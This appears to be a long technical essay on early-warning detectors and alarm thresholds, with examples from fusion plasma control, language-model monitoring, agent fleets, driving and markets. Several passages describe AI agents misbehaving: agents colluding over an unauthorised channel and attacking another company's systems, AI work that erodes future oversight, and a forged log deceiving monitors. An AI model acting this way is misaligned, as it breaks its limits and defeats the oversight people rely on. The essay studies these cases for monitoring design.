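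The masking is complete only because the manager adjusts its rule as a changes. If it always removed 0.6 of the deviation, the multiplier of the controlled queue would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 as a rose from 1.1 to 1.2, and an observer could detect the drift from a long enough record. A learned controller that sees recent measurements may adjust its response even if nobody designed it to, which improves control but makes the drift harder to detect.

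Control engineers have long known that feedback can make faults harder to detect. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes that this happens because feedback generally weakens a fault's effect. Engineers often look for faults by checking the errors in their forecasts of the system's output, called the *output residual*. *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems* (2024) finds that this residual is not enough to detect cyber-attacks on a controlled system, and adds a residual for the control input. *An alternative paradigm of fault diagnosis in dynamic systems* (2022) combines both residuals in a single detector.

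In the queue, recording the effort is enough to estimate a. Suppose the deviation falls from 10 tasks to 5 while the manager removes 6. Without the manager it would have risen to 11, so a is about 1.1. If the manager has to remove 7 tasks to get the same result, a is about 1.2. Noise makes the estimate from any single step imprecise, but averaging over several hundred steps gives a usable one, and the remaining margin is then 10/(a−1). The effort alone is less informative, because it rises by only a sixth between a = 1.1 and a = 1.2 while the margin halves.

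This calculation assumes that we know the effect of the manager's effort. Perhaps a is still 1.1, and the manager removes 7 tasks because one in seven comes back. The record would look the same, but the margin would be about 86 tasks instead of 50. We can't tell the two explanations apart as long as the effort depends only on the size of the queue. We can if the manager also removes two additional tasks at random moments, as a small test input. The next queue is then shorter by 2 if removed tasks stay removed, and by about 1.7 if one in seven comes back.

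*Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) presents a method for calculating such test inputs. In its simulation of a system under feedback control, an input with limited energy was enough to identify the correct one of five similar models after 400 steps, while disturbing the system as little as possible. However, every test uses up a little of the margin it is supposed to measure.

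### A plasma controller that reached its limit

Fusion experiments are a real example of an effort limit. In a tokamak, a *disruption* is a sudden loss of the plasma's confinement, and it can damage the machine. A common cause is the *tearing instability*, which breaks the nested magnetic surfaces that hold the plasma. Higher pressure produces more fusion but usually makes tearing more likely.

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller to command a tokamak's full set of magnetic coils. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, used a learned controller to keep the plasma's pressure high without causing tearing. It adjusted the power of the heating beams and the plasma's shape in DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego.

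The researchers trained a model to forecast the plasma's pressure and its likelihood of tearing (T) 25 milliseconds ahead. The controller then practised on this model. Its reward was the forecast pressure if T was below a threshold k, and k − T otherwise. With a normalised pressure of 2.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the reward is 2.3 when T is 0.49 and −0.01 when T is 0.51. The controller therefore learned to prioritise keeping T below the threshold over raising the pressure.

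In a comparison discharge, a conventional controller held the normalised pressure at 2.3. A large tearing instability appeared after 2.6 seconds and led to a disruption at 3.1 seconds. Later analysis showed that the model could have forecast the instability 200 milliseconds in advance. With the learned controller and thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, the plasma lasted until the planned end of the high-current phase.

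The most cautious controller, which had a threshold of 0.2, failed to prevent a large instability. It kept the estimated likelihood of tearing below 0.2 until 5 seconds into the discharge, but the instability occurred at 5.5 seconds. The forecasting model gave about 300 milliseconds of warning, and the controller tried to lower the beam power further, but the power was already at a lower bound that operators had set to keep the plasma in its high-confinement regime. Seo and colleagues had not included this bound in the training.

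A monitor that tracked only the likelihood of tearing would have rated this plasma the safest of the three for most of the discharge. The beam power would have shown that the controller had no room left to adjust. The comparison has only one discharge per threshold, so it can't establish that 0.5 is better than 0.2 in general. The likelihood estimates come from the prediction model used to train the controller, so the plasma's survival is better evidence of success than a low estimate.

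Later control software at DIII-D makes this kind of limit easier to record. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes a framework in which learned controllers request quantities such as total beam power, and a lower-level program can reject a request because of configured limits. A gap between requested and delivered power is a direct sign that a controller has little room left to adjust. The framework keeps only the last 10 or 20 milliseconds of data for its controllers, so a monitor for slow drifts in control effort would need its own, longer record.

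### Disruption predictors on a new machine

Other learned systems only predict disruptions, so that a separate system can reduce the damage. They need examples of disruptions to learn from, which is a problem for ITER, the large international tokamak under construction. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation*, write that fewer than 1% of ITER's full-power discharges may end in a disruption, and that ITER will have no experimental data at the start. A predictor for ITER would therefore have to learn mostly from other machines.

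Disruption predictors have transferred poorly between tokamaks. *Hybrid deep learning architecture for general disruption prediction across tokamaks* (2020) reports that most earlier data-driven predictors suited one device, with no guarantee that they would work on others. One reason is that disruptions develop differently on different machines. On DIII-D, most follow a magnetic disturbance that has stopped rotating with the plasma, while C-Mod, a smaller machine with metal walls, ran at much higher plasma pressures. *Time Series Viewmakers for Robust Disruption Prediction* (2024), which uses C-Mod as the "new" machine in its tests, notes that many C-Mod discharges behave differently from those on the other two tokamaks in the data.

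Liu and colleagues trained a disruption predictor on EAST, a large superconducting tokamak in China with discharges of about 10 seconds, and tested it on J-TEXT, a smaller tokamak with discharges of less than a second. The predictor detected 91% of disruptions on EAST and raised false alarms in 10% of harmless discharges, but on J-TEXT it raised an alarm in almost every discharge.

They tried three improvements. First, they trained the network on 18 million unlabelled stretches of EAST data, so that it learned how magnetic and X-ray signals normally go together. Second, they simulated plasmas in J-TEXT and calculated what its sensors would have recorded. Third, they made these simulated signals more realistic by giving each frequency its average strength in real EAST data, while keeping the simulated timing. The J-TEXT test used 296 discharges with a disruption and 1,300 without.

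| Version of the predictor | Disruptions detected | False alarms in harmless discharges | Difference, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on EAST only | 99% | 91% | 8 |
| With pretraining | 79% | 56% | 23 |
| With simulated signals as well | 92% | 73% | 19 |
| With adapted simulated signals | 69% | 45% | 24 |

The pretraining helped the predictor tell dangerous discharges from harmless ones. The adapted simulations hardly helped with this. They widened the gap between detections and false alarms by only one point compared with pretraining alone, and mainly made the predictor raise fewer alarms, both true and false. About three out of four alarms from the final version were false. Liu and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose from 50% to 57%, but a predictor that never raised an alarm would have been right in 81% of these discharges. As they describe it, one of the adjustments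 also used measurements from J-TEXT itself, and a machine that has never run would have no such measurements of its own.

Even on a single machine, a new controller changes which plasma states occur and how the heating and coils respond to them. A predictor trained under the old controller may therefore have problems similar to those of a predictor moved from EAST to J-TEXT, so engineers who retrain the controller should test the predictor again.

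### Abrupt changes during training

An AI model can change regime while it learns, even if the process it controls stays the same. Some abilities appear abruptly during training, after the usual test scores have barely changed for a long time. This matters most for a model that keeps learning after deployment, because its operators may not notice a new behaviour until it affects the process.

A proposed early signal uses the model's *losses*, which measure how wrong it is on individual examples:

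1. Choose a fixed set of test examples.
2. At regular intervals during training, record the loss on each one.
3. Over a sliding window, calculate the *covariance matrix*, which contains the variance of every loss and shows how strongly each pair of losses rises and falls together.
4. Calculate the matrix's eigenvalues, which give the sizes of the separate patterns of joint fluctuation, and take the variance of these eigenvalues.

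Suppose there are four examples and the loss on each fluctuates with a variance of 1. If the fluctuations are independent, all four eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 1 and their variance is zero. If every pair of losses has a correlation of 0.6, the eigenvalues are 2.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and their variance is about 1.1. The average loss may be the same in both cases.

An early signal may exist because a new skill helps with many examples at once. When training begins to make small changes in the direction that will produce the skill, the losses on those examples should start to fluctuate together. The losses fall only later, once the model has moved far enough in that direction. Calculating the signal takes little compute because it only requires running the model on the test examples.

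The main objection is that the losses can fluctuate together without an abrupt change following. A skill the model learns gradually also affects many examples at once, so one eigenvalue would separate from the rest in that case too. The signal may therefore show that the model is learning something shared across examples, but not whether the change will be sudden. Another difficulty is that the losses can't show a tendency to deceive forming unless someone includes examples that reveal it.

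Noise can also distort this signal, as it distorts variance in ecology. If a higher learning rate doubles the size of every fluctuation, the eigenvalues become four times as large and their variance sixteen times as large, even though the correlations do not change. Dividing the variance by the square of the average eigenvalue removes this effect. An operator would still need records of training runs without abrupt changes to know how often the corrected signal rises for harmless reasons.

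### Forecasting when a chatbot's answers will turn harmful

A finished model can also shift from acceptable answers to harmful ones during a conversation. In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) claim that a single formula can forecast this shift. "Fusion-fission" refers to the way the model's internal vectors cluster and separate from layer to layer, which they compare to groups of animals that merge and split. The paper continues a line of work that includes *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), which studied small models like those that run on phones.

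The formula uses three vectors from a late layer of the model. C is the average internal state over the conversation so far. B is the average for a few sample phrases of the desirable kind, such as "The Earth is round", and D is the average for undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is flat". The forecast depends on

x = C·(D − B),

where the dot stands for the scalar product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. If x is positive, the conversation is closer to the undesirable phrases in this sense, and the next answer should be undesirable from the start. If x is negative, the answer begins well, and what happens next depends on B·(D − B). When this is negative, good answers reinforce themselves. When it is positive, every good phrase moves the conversation toward the bad ones.

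A small example shows how this can happen. Let B = (1, 0), D = (1.5, 1) and C = (1, −2). Then x is −1.5, and B·(D − B) is 0.5. Each desirable phrase contributes 0.5 to a total that starts at −1.5, so the total reaches zero after three phrases, and the answer should then turn undesirable. Johnson and Huo multiply this count by a factor for the way the model weights earlier text, which equals 1 here:

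n* = [C·(D − B) / B·(B − D)] · exp(B·(C − B)).

Johnson and Huo tested the formula on seven models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters, using three prompts such as "Are vaccines dangerous?". In 19 of 21 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether the undesirable content would appear immediately or later. This result is weaker than it seems. The test checked only "immediately" or "later", not the predicted number of phrases. Johnson and Huo compare the result with coin flips, but if most cases fell into one category, always naming that category would also have scored well. They also let each model generate the first word or word fragment of its answer before calculating the forecast, so the forecast already used the beginning of the response.

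Johnson and Huo's largest test used 207,443 chatbot responses from conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. Other researchers released these data 11 months after Johnson and Huo had published their predictions. As predicted, the share of undesirable content earlier in the conversation was the strongest predictor of another undesirable response, with an odds ratio of 4.7. An undesirable user message just before the response had an odds ratio of 2.7, and the length of the conversation made no detectable difference.

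However, this test used labels the data's creators had attached to the messages, not the models' internal states. It supports the idea that undesirable content tends to continue, but it doesn't test the formula for x. This pattern can also arise without any shift. If some conversations have a constant 5% rate of undesirable responses and others a constant 40%, the share of such responses so far still predicts the next one. Comparing each conversation with shuffled versions of itself removes this effect. Some clustering remained, but the correlation between successive responses was only 0.09.

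All 19 participants had reported harm, so the data have the same weakness as ecological records chosen because they ended in collapse. None of the tests measured how often the formula would raise false alarms in ordinary conversations, or how much lead time it would give. Applying the formula also requires the model's internal state, which companies that sell access to their best models rarely share with outsiders.

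### Alarms before a language model starts repeating itself

In a *repetition loop*, a language model repeats the same text until it reaches its length limit. The first word of a loop can be identified, so researchers can test whether an alarm comes before the loop or only after it has begun. For *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) collected ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from the open models Apertus, Llama and Mistral. An AI judge marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked and corrected its labels in the test data.

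They tested *probes*, simple formulas that score the model's internal activity at each *token* (a word or word fragment). They set each alarm threshold on separate data so that at most 5% of healthy responses would raise an alarm, then recorded when the first alarm occurred.

AUROC proved almost useless for choosing a probe. Every loop ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens, so a rule that raised an alarm at the last permitted token had a nearly perfect AUROC without ever giving advance warning. On Apertus, the AUROC was above 0.96 whichever layer a probe used, but the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as large a share of the last 256 tokens before the loop as the probe at the worst layer.

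On Apertus and Llama, the first alarm came before the loop began in more than half of the loops that triggered one. The median lead was 137 to 232 tokens, or about three to five seconds at 50 tokens a second. That is enough time for software to stop the response but not for a person to read it. On Mistral, most alarms came after the loop began, so a method that warns of the failure in one model may detect it in another only after it has started.

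An alarm can also come early by chance. If a loop starts at token 3,000 out of 4,096, an alarm at a random position has a 73% chance of preceding it. De Negri and colleagues therefore compared every method with random alarms that had the same false-alarm limit. The probes did clearly better than chance on Apertus and Llama, and somewhat better on Mistral. Six simpler rules, based on repetition in the text, the model's confidence or the length of the response, did hardly better than chance.

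More elaborate probes, which also adjusted a copy of the model's lower layers, flagged more than twice as many of the tokens just before a loop. They did so largely by flagging the same responses long before the loop began, and their first alarm came before the loop only slightly more often. The early flags may indicate that some responses are likely to fail from an early stage, or they may be unrelated to the coming loop.

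Repetition is an easy case for this kind of test because reviewers can usually agree on when it starts. When a fleet of agents gradually stops following its instructions, there may be no single starting point, so researchers would have to define one before they could measure a lead time.

### Fleets of agents

Research on how agents behave over long periods is scarce. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 262 papers on testing AI agents by their main subject. Only 14 deal mainly with whether an agent stays reliable over time, compared with 105 on its behaviour in general. Operators of a fleet therefore have few published methods for testing this.

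An incident in July 2026 shows how long it can take to detect a change in a fleet of AI agents. During a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

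According to METR's investigation, the roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, so the normal number of messages was zero. A monitor could have detected the change without a statistical test by raising an alarm at the first message, provided that it covered the channel the agents were using.

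Counting is harder when the agents' work affects the monitoring. The research group EleutherAI has modeled this problem mathematically for AI systems that help develop their successors. The model divides the systems' work into cooperative work, which keeps future systems easy to oversee, and uncooperative work, which makes them harder to oversee or correct. Each kind tends to lead to more of the same in the next generation. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative work by accident, and developers find and correct part of it.

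With the group's central estimates, uncooperative work settles at about 25% of the total, well above the group's somewhat arbitrary 10% threshold for high risk. Halving the accident rate brings it just under 10%. In the median failing case, this share passes 20% about 1.4 years after AI contributes as much to AI development as people do, assuming steady exponential growth. In the fastest cases, it does so after about five months. No single event marks the loss of control, so a detector for abrupt changes would have little to find.

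The model's most important result for monitoring is that every safe path has an unsafe one that looks almost the same. Developers see only the misbehaviour that their checks detect, and uncooperative work makes those checks less effective. The observed rate is 3% if 5% of the work is uncooperative and the checks detect 60% of it, but also if 12% is uncooperative and the checks detect 25% of it. As with the controlled queue, the measurement can stay constant while the margin shrinks.

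Many of the model's unsafe paths don't resemble any safe path, so a high rate of observed misbehaviour is stronger evidence of danger than a low rate is of safety. EleutherAI doesn't claim to have built a working warning system, and the results depend heavily on quantities that nobody has measured well. The model also assumes that all misbehaviour reproduces itself in later systems, which the group says is not true today.

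The group suggests estimating how much misbehaviour the checks miss by applying new tests to old AI models. If better tests stop finding additional misbehaviour in a model from two years ago, the rate they measure is probably close to the true one. Dividing the rate developers reported at the time by this later rate gives the fraction of misbehaviour the old checks caught. So far, newer tests still find more misbehaviour in the same models, according to results in Anthropic's published model reports, so the rates developers observe today are probably too low by an unknown amount.

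## Setting the alarm threshold

A detector can be right 99% of the time and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a fleet of agents every hour, catches 99% of dangerous events and raises an alarm in 1% of quiet hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so it raises about 88 false alarms a year. If one dangerous event occurs a year, only about 1 alarm in 90 is real. Catching every event would hardly change this. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise a false alarm in only about 1 quiet hour in 8,800.

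### The costs of misses and false alarms

An alarm that is real 1 time in 90 may still be worth acting on. Let p be the probability that the fleet is in danger, given the latest reading. Let F be the cost of responding when nothing is wrong, and M the damage that a response to a real event prevents. Responding wastes (1−p)·F on average, and not responding costs p·M, so the operator should respond when

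p·M > (1−p)·F.

To apply this to a detector, let R be the probability of the reading in a dangerous hour divided by its probability in a quiet one. If π is the share of hours in which an event occurs, Bayes' rule turns the condition into

R > (F/M)·(1−π)/π.

An alarm from the hourly monitor has an R of 0.99/0.01, or 99. If an event does $1 million of damage and a needless stop of the fleet costs $1,000, R must exceed about 8.8 to justify a stop, so the operator should respond to every alarm. Each year, the 88 false alarms cost $88,000, and the responses prevent $990,000 of damage on average. If a needless stop costs $20,000, the limit rises to 175 and the alarm no longer justifies a stop, because the false alarms would cost about $1.75 million a year, more than the damage prevented.

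F may include physical danger. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing or bearing a load, so the right response may be a controlled move to a safer position. Milder responses justify lower thresholds. If holding back new tasks costs $500 and prevents the same damage as a $20,000 stop, it is worthwhile when p exceeds 0.05%, while the stop is worthwhile only when p exceeds 2%.

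The threshold also depends on how long the response takes, which can matter more than the costs. Suppose a runaway queue grows by 10% per step and the system fails at 1,000 tasks. If the response takes 10 steps, the alarm must sound by about 385 tasks; if it takes 20, by about 149. If the healthy queue's length follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 tasks and a standard deviation of 23, it practically never reaches 385 by chance, but it exceeds 149 in about 1.6% of steps. Making the response faster may therefore remove more false alarms than improving the detector.

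### Why "five standard deviations" has no fixed meaning

Engineers often avoid these calculations by setting the limit at a round number of standard deviations above the average. The false-alarm rate then depends on how the noise is distributed. With one independent reading a second, Gaussian noise exceeds five standard deviations about once in 40 days. Noise with the same variance from a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has a tail index of 3, exceeds that limit about every 10 minutes.

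Even with the limit at ten standard deviations, the Student-t noise exceeds it about every 80 minutes. To get one false alarm in 40 days, the limit would have to be about 90 standard deviations. The standard deviation mainly reflects the size of ordinary fluctuations, whereas false alarms come from the rare large ones.

A better approach is to choose the false-alarm rate first, then use scores from a quiet period to set the threshold. A *conformal threshold* does this by ranking each new score against the quiet ones. With 999 quiet scores, an alarm that sounds only when a new score exceeds all of them has a false-alarm probability of at most 1 in 1,000, whatever the noise distribution. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) reports that such a threshold, on data taken every 10 seconds, gives a false alarm roughly every three hours, or about one reading in a thousand.

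The guarantee requires the new quiet scores to be exchangeable with the old ones. Keeping false alarms rare also requires a long record. At one reading a second, limiting them to one every 40 days takes 40 days of quiet data. Fitting a formula to the tail needs less data, but estimates from a few extremes are imprecise.

### Too few past events

Data from a period without events can be used to set the false-alarm rate, but not to estimate how many real events the detector will miss. If a detector caught all three of a fleet's past runaways, its catch rate could still be low, since a detector that catches only 37% of events would catch all three 5% of the time. It would have to catch 59 events in a row to show with 95% confidence that its catch rate exceeds 95%. Choosing the threshold using the same few events makes the test easier to pass, and in the honeybee study even a threshold chosen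 this way gave poor results.

More measurements of the same few events add little information. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) models a system that switches at random between a calm regime and a crisis. If a crisis begins in one calm hour out of 1,000 and lasts 100 hours on average, then by Poudel's formula a year of hourly data contains only about eight nearly independent blocks, each about six weeks long.

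Poudel also derives how a model's error rate changes when crises become more or less common:

change in error = (future crisis share − past crisis share) · (error in crises − error in calm).

If a model errs in 5% of calm hours and 40% of crisis hours, and crises go from 10% of hours to 30%, its overall error rate rises by 7 percentage points. On 25 years of stock indices, a penalty based on this calculation tracked the actual losses in accuracy fairly closely (rank correlation 0.73). But it used the proportion of the later period spent in crisis, which nobody knows in advance. A version calculated from past data alone showed no significant correlation, because the past data was enough to recognise a crisis but not to predict when the next one would start.

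The best way to measure how often a monitor catches hazardous events is to create them, either in simulation or by staging faults in a system where they do little harm. For example, an engineer could give a test fleet tasks that spawn extra tasks and count how often the monitor reacts in time. This measures the catch rate only for faults someone thought to stage.

If events occur but take a lot of work to confirm, a model can label most cases and people can check a small sample. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, cite a method by Zhang and colleagues that combines the model's labels with the human ones and still limits false alarms. The method can't make up for missing data on events that have never happened.

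### A changing baseline

A threshold set on data from a quiet month may be wrong the next month. *Segmented Confidence Sequences and Multi-Scale Adaptive Confidence Segments for Anomaly Detection* (Li and Gautam, 2025) proposes two adaptive thresholds that divide the data into segments and adjust to each. On wafer-manufacturing data, they had higher F1 scores than percentile thresholds and rolling quantiles. The F1 score combines the share of events caught with the share of alarms that are real.

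Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, compare fixed and adaptive thresholds on the errors of the same forecasting models. For each new error, their monitor calculates

p = (1 + weight of the past errors at least as large) / (1 + weight of all past errors).

The value p is the estimated probability of seeing an error at least as large as the new one when nothing is wrong. The monitor raises an alarm when p falls below a chosen rate. For example, if four of 99 equally weighted past errors are larger than the new one, p is 5%.

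The adaptive version keeps adjusting the weights so that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as it should be in a healthy system. It can learn, for example, that errors from the same time on earlier days are the most relevant. If the four larger errors came from irrelevant times and each have a weight of only 0.1, p falls to about 1.5%.

The results below are averages over seven groups of data, with forecasts from a model called Chronos.

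| Threshold | False alarms, share of normal readings | Gap between stated and actual false-alarm rate | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, assumes a bell curve | 12.3% | 7.5 points | 0.72 |
| Fixed conformal | 11.1% | 3.8 points | 0.86 |
| Adaptive conformal | 7.7% | 2.5 points | 0.91 |

The adaptive threshold did best on all three measures, but results differed more between groups of data than between methods. The F1 score used here is also lenient, because one alarm anywhere in an anomalous stretch counts as detecting the whole stretch. Martinez Gil and colleagues chose each method's cut-off using the correct labels, which an operator can't do. Even with that advantage, a false-alarm rate of 7.7% would mean about 110 false alarms a day at one reading a minute.

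The adaptive version's guarantee is weaker than it looks from the formula, because the actual false-alarm rate can exceed the chosen one. The possible excess depends on how much the distribution of new readings differs from that of the old ones, which an operator can't measure directly.

Adaptation can be dangerous in a hazard detector, whether it uses SPOT or a forecasting model that keeps learning. Martinez Gil and colleagues report that their method detects the transition into an anomalous stretch and then quickly adapts to it. They count this as an advantage because it avoids repeated alarms, but it would also make a lasting danger look normal.

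A slow drift may never trigger an alarm. Suppose the limit is 30 tasks above the average of the last 100 steps, and the queue grows by 0.1 tasks per step. The queue's trend is then only about 5 tasks above the moving average, although the queue grows by 100 tasks every 1,000 steps.

A second limit that doesn't adapt prevents this. In the queue with a fold, it could be 150 tasks, below the threshold of 180. However, someone has to know where the danger begins and move the limit when conditions change, because the threshold falls to 120 as outside arrivals rise from 9 to 24 per step.

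### Many signals at once

A monitor for a fleet may watch a thousand signals, such as each agent's queue. If each signal raises a false alarm in 0.1% of hours and the signals are independent, there will be at least one false alarm in 63% of hours. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of signals. To keep the total at 1% of hours, each signal may raise a false alarm in only 0.001% of hours.

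Monitoring many signals instead of one requires a higher limit for each signal, and the size of the increase depends on the tails of the noise. With Gaussian noise, the limit rises from 2.3 to 4.3 standard deviations. With the Student-t noise, it rises from 2.6 to 28. A conformal threshold would need about 100,000 quiet hours per signal, or more than 11 years.

Bonferroni's correction works even if the signals are correlated, but is then stricter than necessary. If all thousand queues rise and fall with the same workload, they behave more like a single signal. An operator can instead count how many signals exceed a low limit at the same time. If each does so in 1% of hours, the average count is 10, and a count of 25 would be very unlikely if the signals were independent. The count can detect a mild change across the whole fleet that no single signal would reveal. It would miss a runaway in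 one agent's queue, so an operator may need both the count and the corrected thresholds on individual signals.

### Combining detectors

Several detectors may also watch for the same event. The operator can respond when any detector raises an alarm, when all of them do, or when a majority do. For the table, we assume each detector catches 90% of events and raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet hours, independently of the others.

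| Rule | Events caught | False alarms a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One detector alone | 90% | 88 |
| Any of two | 99% | 174 |
| Both of two | 81% | 0.9 |
| At least two of three | 97% | 2.6 |

Requiring alarms from two out of three detectors gives fewer false alarms and fewer missed hazards than a single detector, but only because the detectors' errors are independent. If half of each detector's false alarms came from a nightly backup that triggers all three, requiring two alarms would still leave about 44 false alarms a year. Martinez Gil and colleagues take the median p over forecasts made 1 to 15 steps ahead, which is much like a majority vote. All 15 forecasts come from the same model, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

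Shared blind spots also limit how many events a group of detectors can catch. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary work by two Federal Reserve economists, gives the example of several monitors that all read the same audit log of a coding agent. One forged log would deceive them all, and adding more monitors of the same kind wouldn't help, just as adding more forecasting models that share the same errors doesn't help.

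A weighted rule accounts for differences in detector quality. If the detectors are independent, the operator multiplies their values of R and compares the product with the limit from the cost calculation. Suppose a strong detector catches 90% of events and gives false alarms in 1% of quiet hours, while a weak one catches 60% and gives false alarms in 5%. The strong detector's R is 90 when it sounds an alarm and 0.10 when it stays silent, while the weak detector's R is 12 or 0.42.

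| Who raises an alarm | Combined R | Respond if a needless stop costs $1,000? | Respond if it costs $20,000? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong detector only | 38 | yes | no |
| Weak detector only | 1.2 | no | no |
| Both | 1,080 | yes | yes |

The relative harm of false alarms and missed hazards therefore determines whether the strong detector is enough or both detectors must agree. Multiplying the detectors' evidence overstates it when they make the same mistakes, and correcting the weights requires data from past events, which are scarce. A majority vote doesn't need these weights.

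Taking the median of the sensor readings instead of their average stops one faulty or hacked sensor from dominating the result. But Nagaraj and Lee note that for Gaussian noise, the median has about 1.57 times the variance of the average, so it needs about 57% more sensors to achieve the same precision when all of them work.

### Driver takeovers at a fixed false-alarm rate

Researchers can make a test more realistic by fixing the number of false alarms per hour and reporting how many events a detector catches. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for cars with driving assistance. The benchmark contains 162 hours of everyday driving by 150 people, with 3,593 changes of control. In a *handover* the driver switches the assistance on, and in a *takeover* control returns to the driver. A model must predict from five seconds of data whether a change of control will follow within three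 seconds.

The takeover test has two versions. In the detection version, the model receives data on the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel, so it can detect a takeover that has already begun. In the anticipation version, the model doesn't receive these inputs, and its data end at least one second before the driver acts. The table gives the share of events that the best models caught for drivers who were not in the training data.

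| Task | 0.5 false alarms an hour | 1 an hour | 2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takeover, driver's actions visible | 27% | 28% | 32% |
| Handover | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| Takeover, before the driver acts | 1% | 2% | 2% |

The 2% in the last row is 2 of 92 takeovers, at one false alarm an hour. Allowing four times as many false alarms helps little, so the threshold isn't the main obstacle. Longer records, video and larger models didn't raise the anticipation scores much above chance either. Wang and colleagues conclude that the data probably contain little information about a takeover before the driver acts, and suggest measuring gaze or bodily signals.

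Most of the detection alarms are nevertheless right because takeovers were frequent in the test drives, with 217 in about 16 hours. The detector caught 28% of them, or about 60, and raised about 16 false alarms. If takeovers happened only once every hundred hours, more than 99% of the same detector's alarms would be false. In the anticipation test, where the detector found only 2 events, about 1 alarm in 9 was real.

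The average also hides poor results in the most serious cases. Detection worked well when only the steering assistance switched off, scoring 0.72 on a precision-recall measure where 1 is perfect, but it scored only 0.05 when steering and speed control switched off together. The false-alarm results come from a single training run. Wang and colleagues also used the test drives to choose each threshold so that it gave exactly the intended number of false alarms, whereas a carmaker has to set the threshold before the drive.

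### Thresholds that don't transfer

A threshold that gives one false alarm an hour for one driver may give ten for another. In BATON, a simple model scored 0.45 at predicting handovers on later drives by people it had been trained on, but only 0.24 on new drivers, most of whom also had a different car. This comparison is approximate because the scores also depend on how common handovers are in each test. The gap was much smaller for takeover detection (0.53 against 0.48). The plasma predictor moved from EAST to J-TEXT had a more extreme version of the same problem and raised alarms in almost every discharge.

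The usual remedy is to keep the target false-alarm rate and recalculate the threshold on quiet data from the new system. This corrects the number of false alarms but doesn't help if the detector ranks the new system's dangerous states as safe.

A threshold may need recalibrating even when the machine stays the same. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that evidence from one configuration may not hold after a material change, and a software update to the controller can be such a change. When it is, only quiet readings recorded since the update can be used for calibration. A team that makes such an update every week never has more than 168 hourly readings to work with, so a conformal threshold can't guarantee fewer than about one false alarm a week.

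### Alarms that remove their own evidence

A successful response to an alarm prevents the event that would have confirmed the alarm. Suppose 80 out of 100 alarms would have ended in an overload without a response, and the response prevents nine out of ten of those overloads. The record then contains only 8 overloads. Someone who counts them will conclude that 8% of the alarms were real, when in fact 80% were, and may raise the threshold. A detector retrained on this record would greatly underestimate the risk of an overload at the most dangerous readings.

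The most reliable remedy is to withhold the response at random. If the operator does nothing after 10 randomly chosen alarms and 8 overloads follow, the true share of alarms that are real is probably between 44% and 97%. This estimate is imprecise, and the operator had to allow eight overloads to get it. Researchers can sometimes accept the failures in such a comparison, as at DIII-D, where a discharge under a conventional controller ended in a disruption. The method is unsuitable for an operator who expects a single failure to destroy the machine.

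Milder tests provide weaker evidence. After an alarm, the operator could hold back outside tasks for a few steps and count how many new tasks each finished one creates. If this multiplier is still above 1, the alarm was probably right. The operator could also simulate what would have happened without the response, starting from the recorded state. The result depends on the simulator's accuracy, and a simulator that lacks the dangerous feedback will make every alarm look false.

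### Market circuit breakers

Stock exchanges use thresholds that they announce in advance and don't adjust to current conditions. Since 2013, US exchanges have paused trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. (The 15-minute pauses don't apply late in the afternoon.) These *circuit breakers* require no forecast, and a crisis can't raise their thresholds and stop them from triggering. But a 7% fall is more unusual in a calm market than in a volatile one. It is ten standard deviations if the standard deviation of daily changes is 0.7%, and only two if it is 3.5%.

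A known threshold can change the behaviour it is meant to control. Traders who expect a trading pause may sell early for fear of being unable to sell later, which pushes the price toward the threshold (the *magnet effect*). Hui Chen and colleagues found in a theoretical model that a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile near the threshold and the market more likely to reach it.

China's experience in January 2016 fits this account. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the rule's first day in force, the market reached both limits. It reached both again on 7 January and closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a weakening currency, so we can't tell from two days of falling prices how much the rule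 contributed.

The US pauses took effect on four days in March 2020. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that the pauses had calmed the market without causing harm, though its members included the exchanges that operate them. A magnet effect is also hard to measure, because a market close to the threshold is already falling for some other reason.

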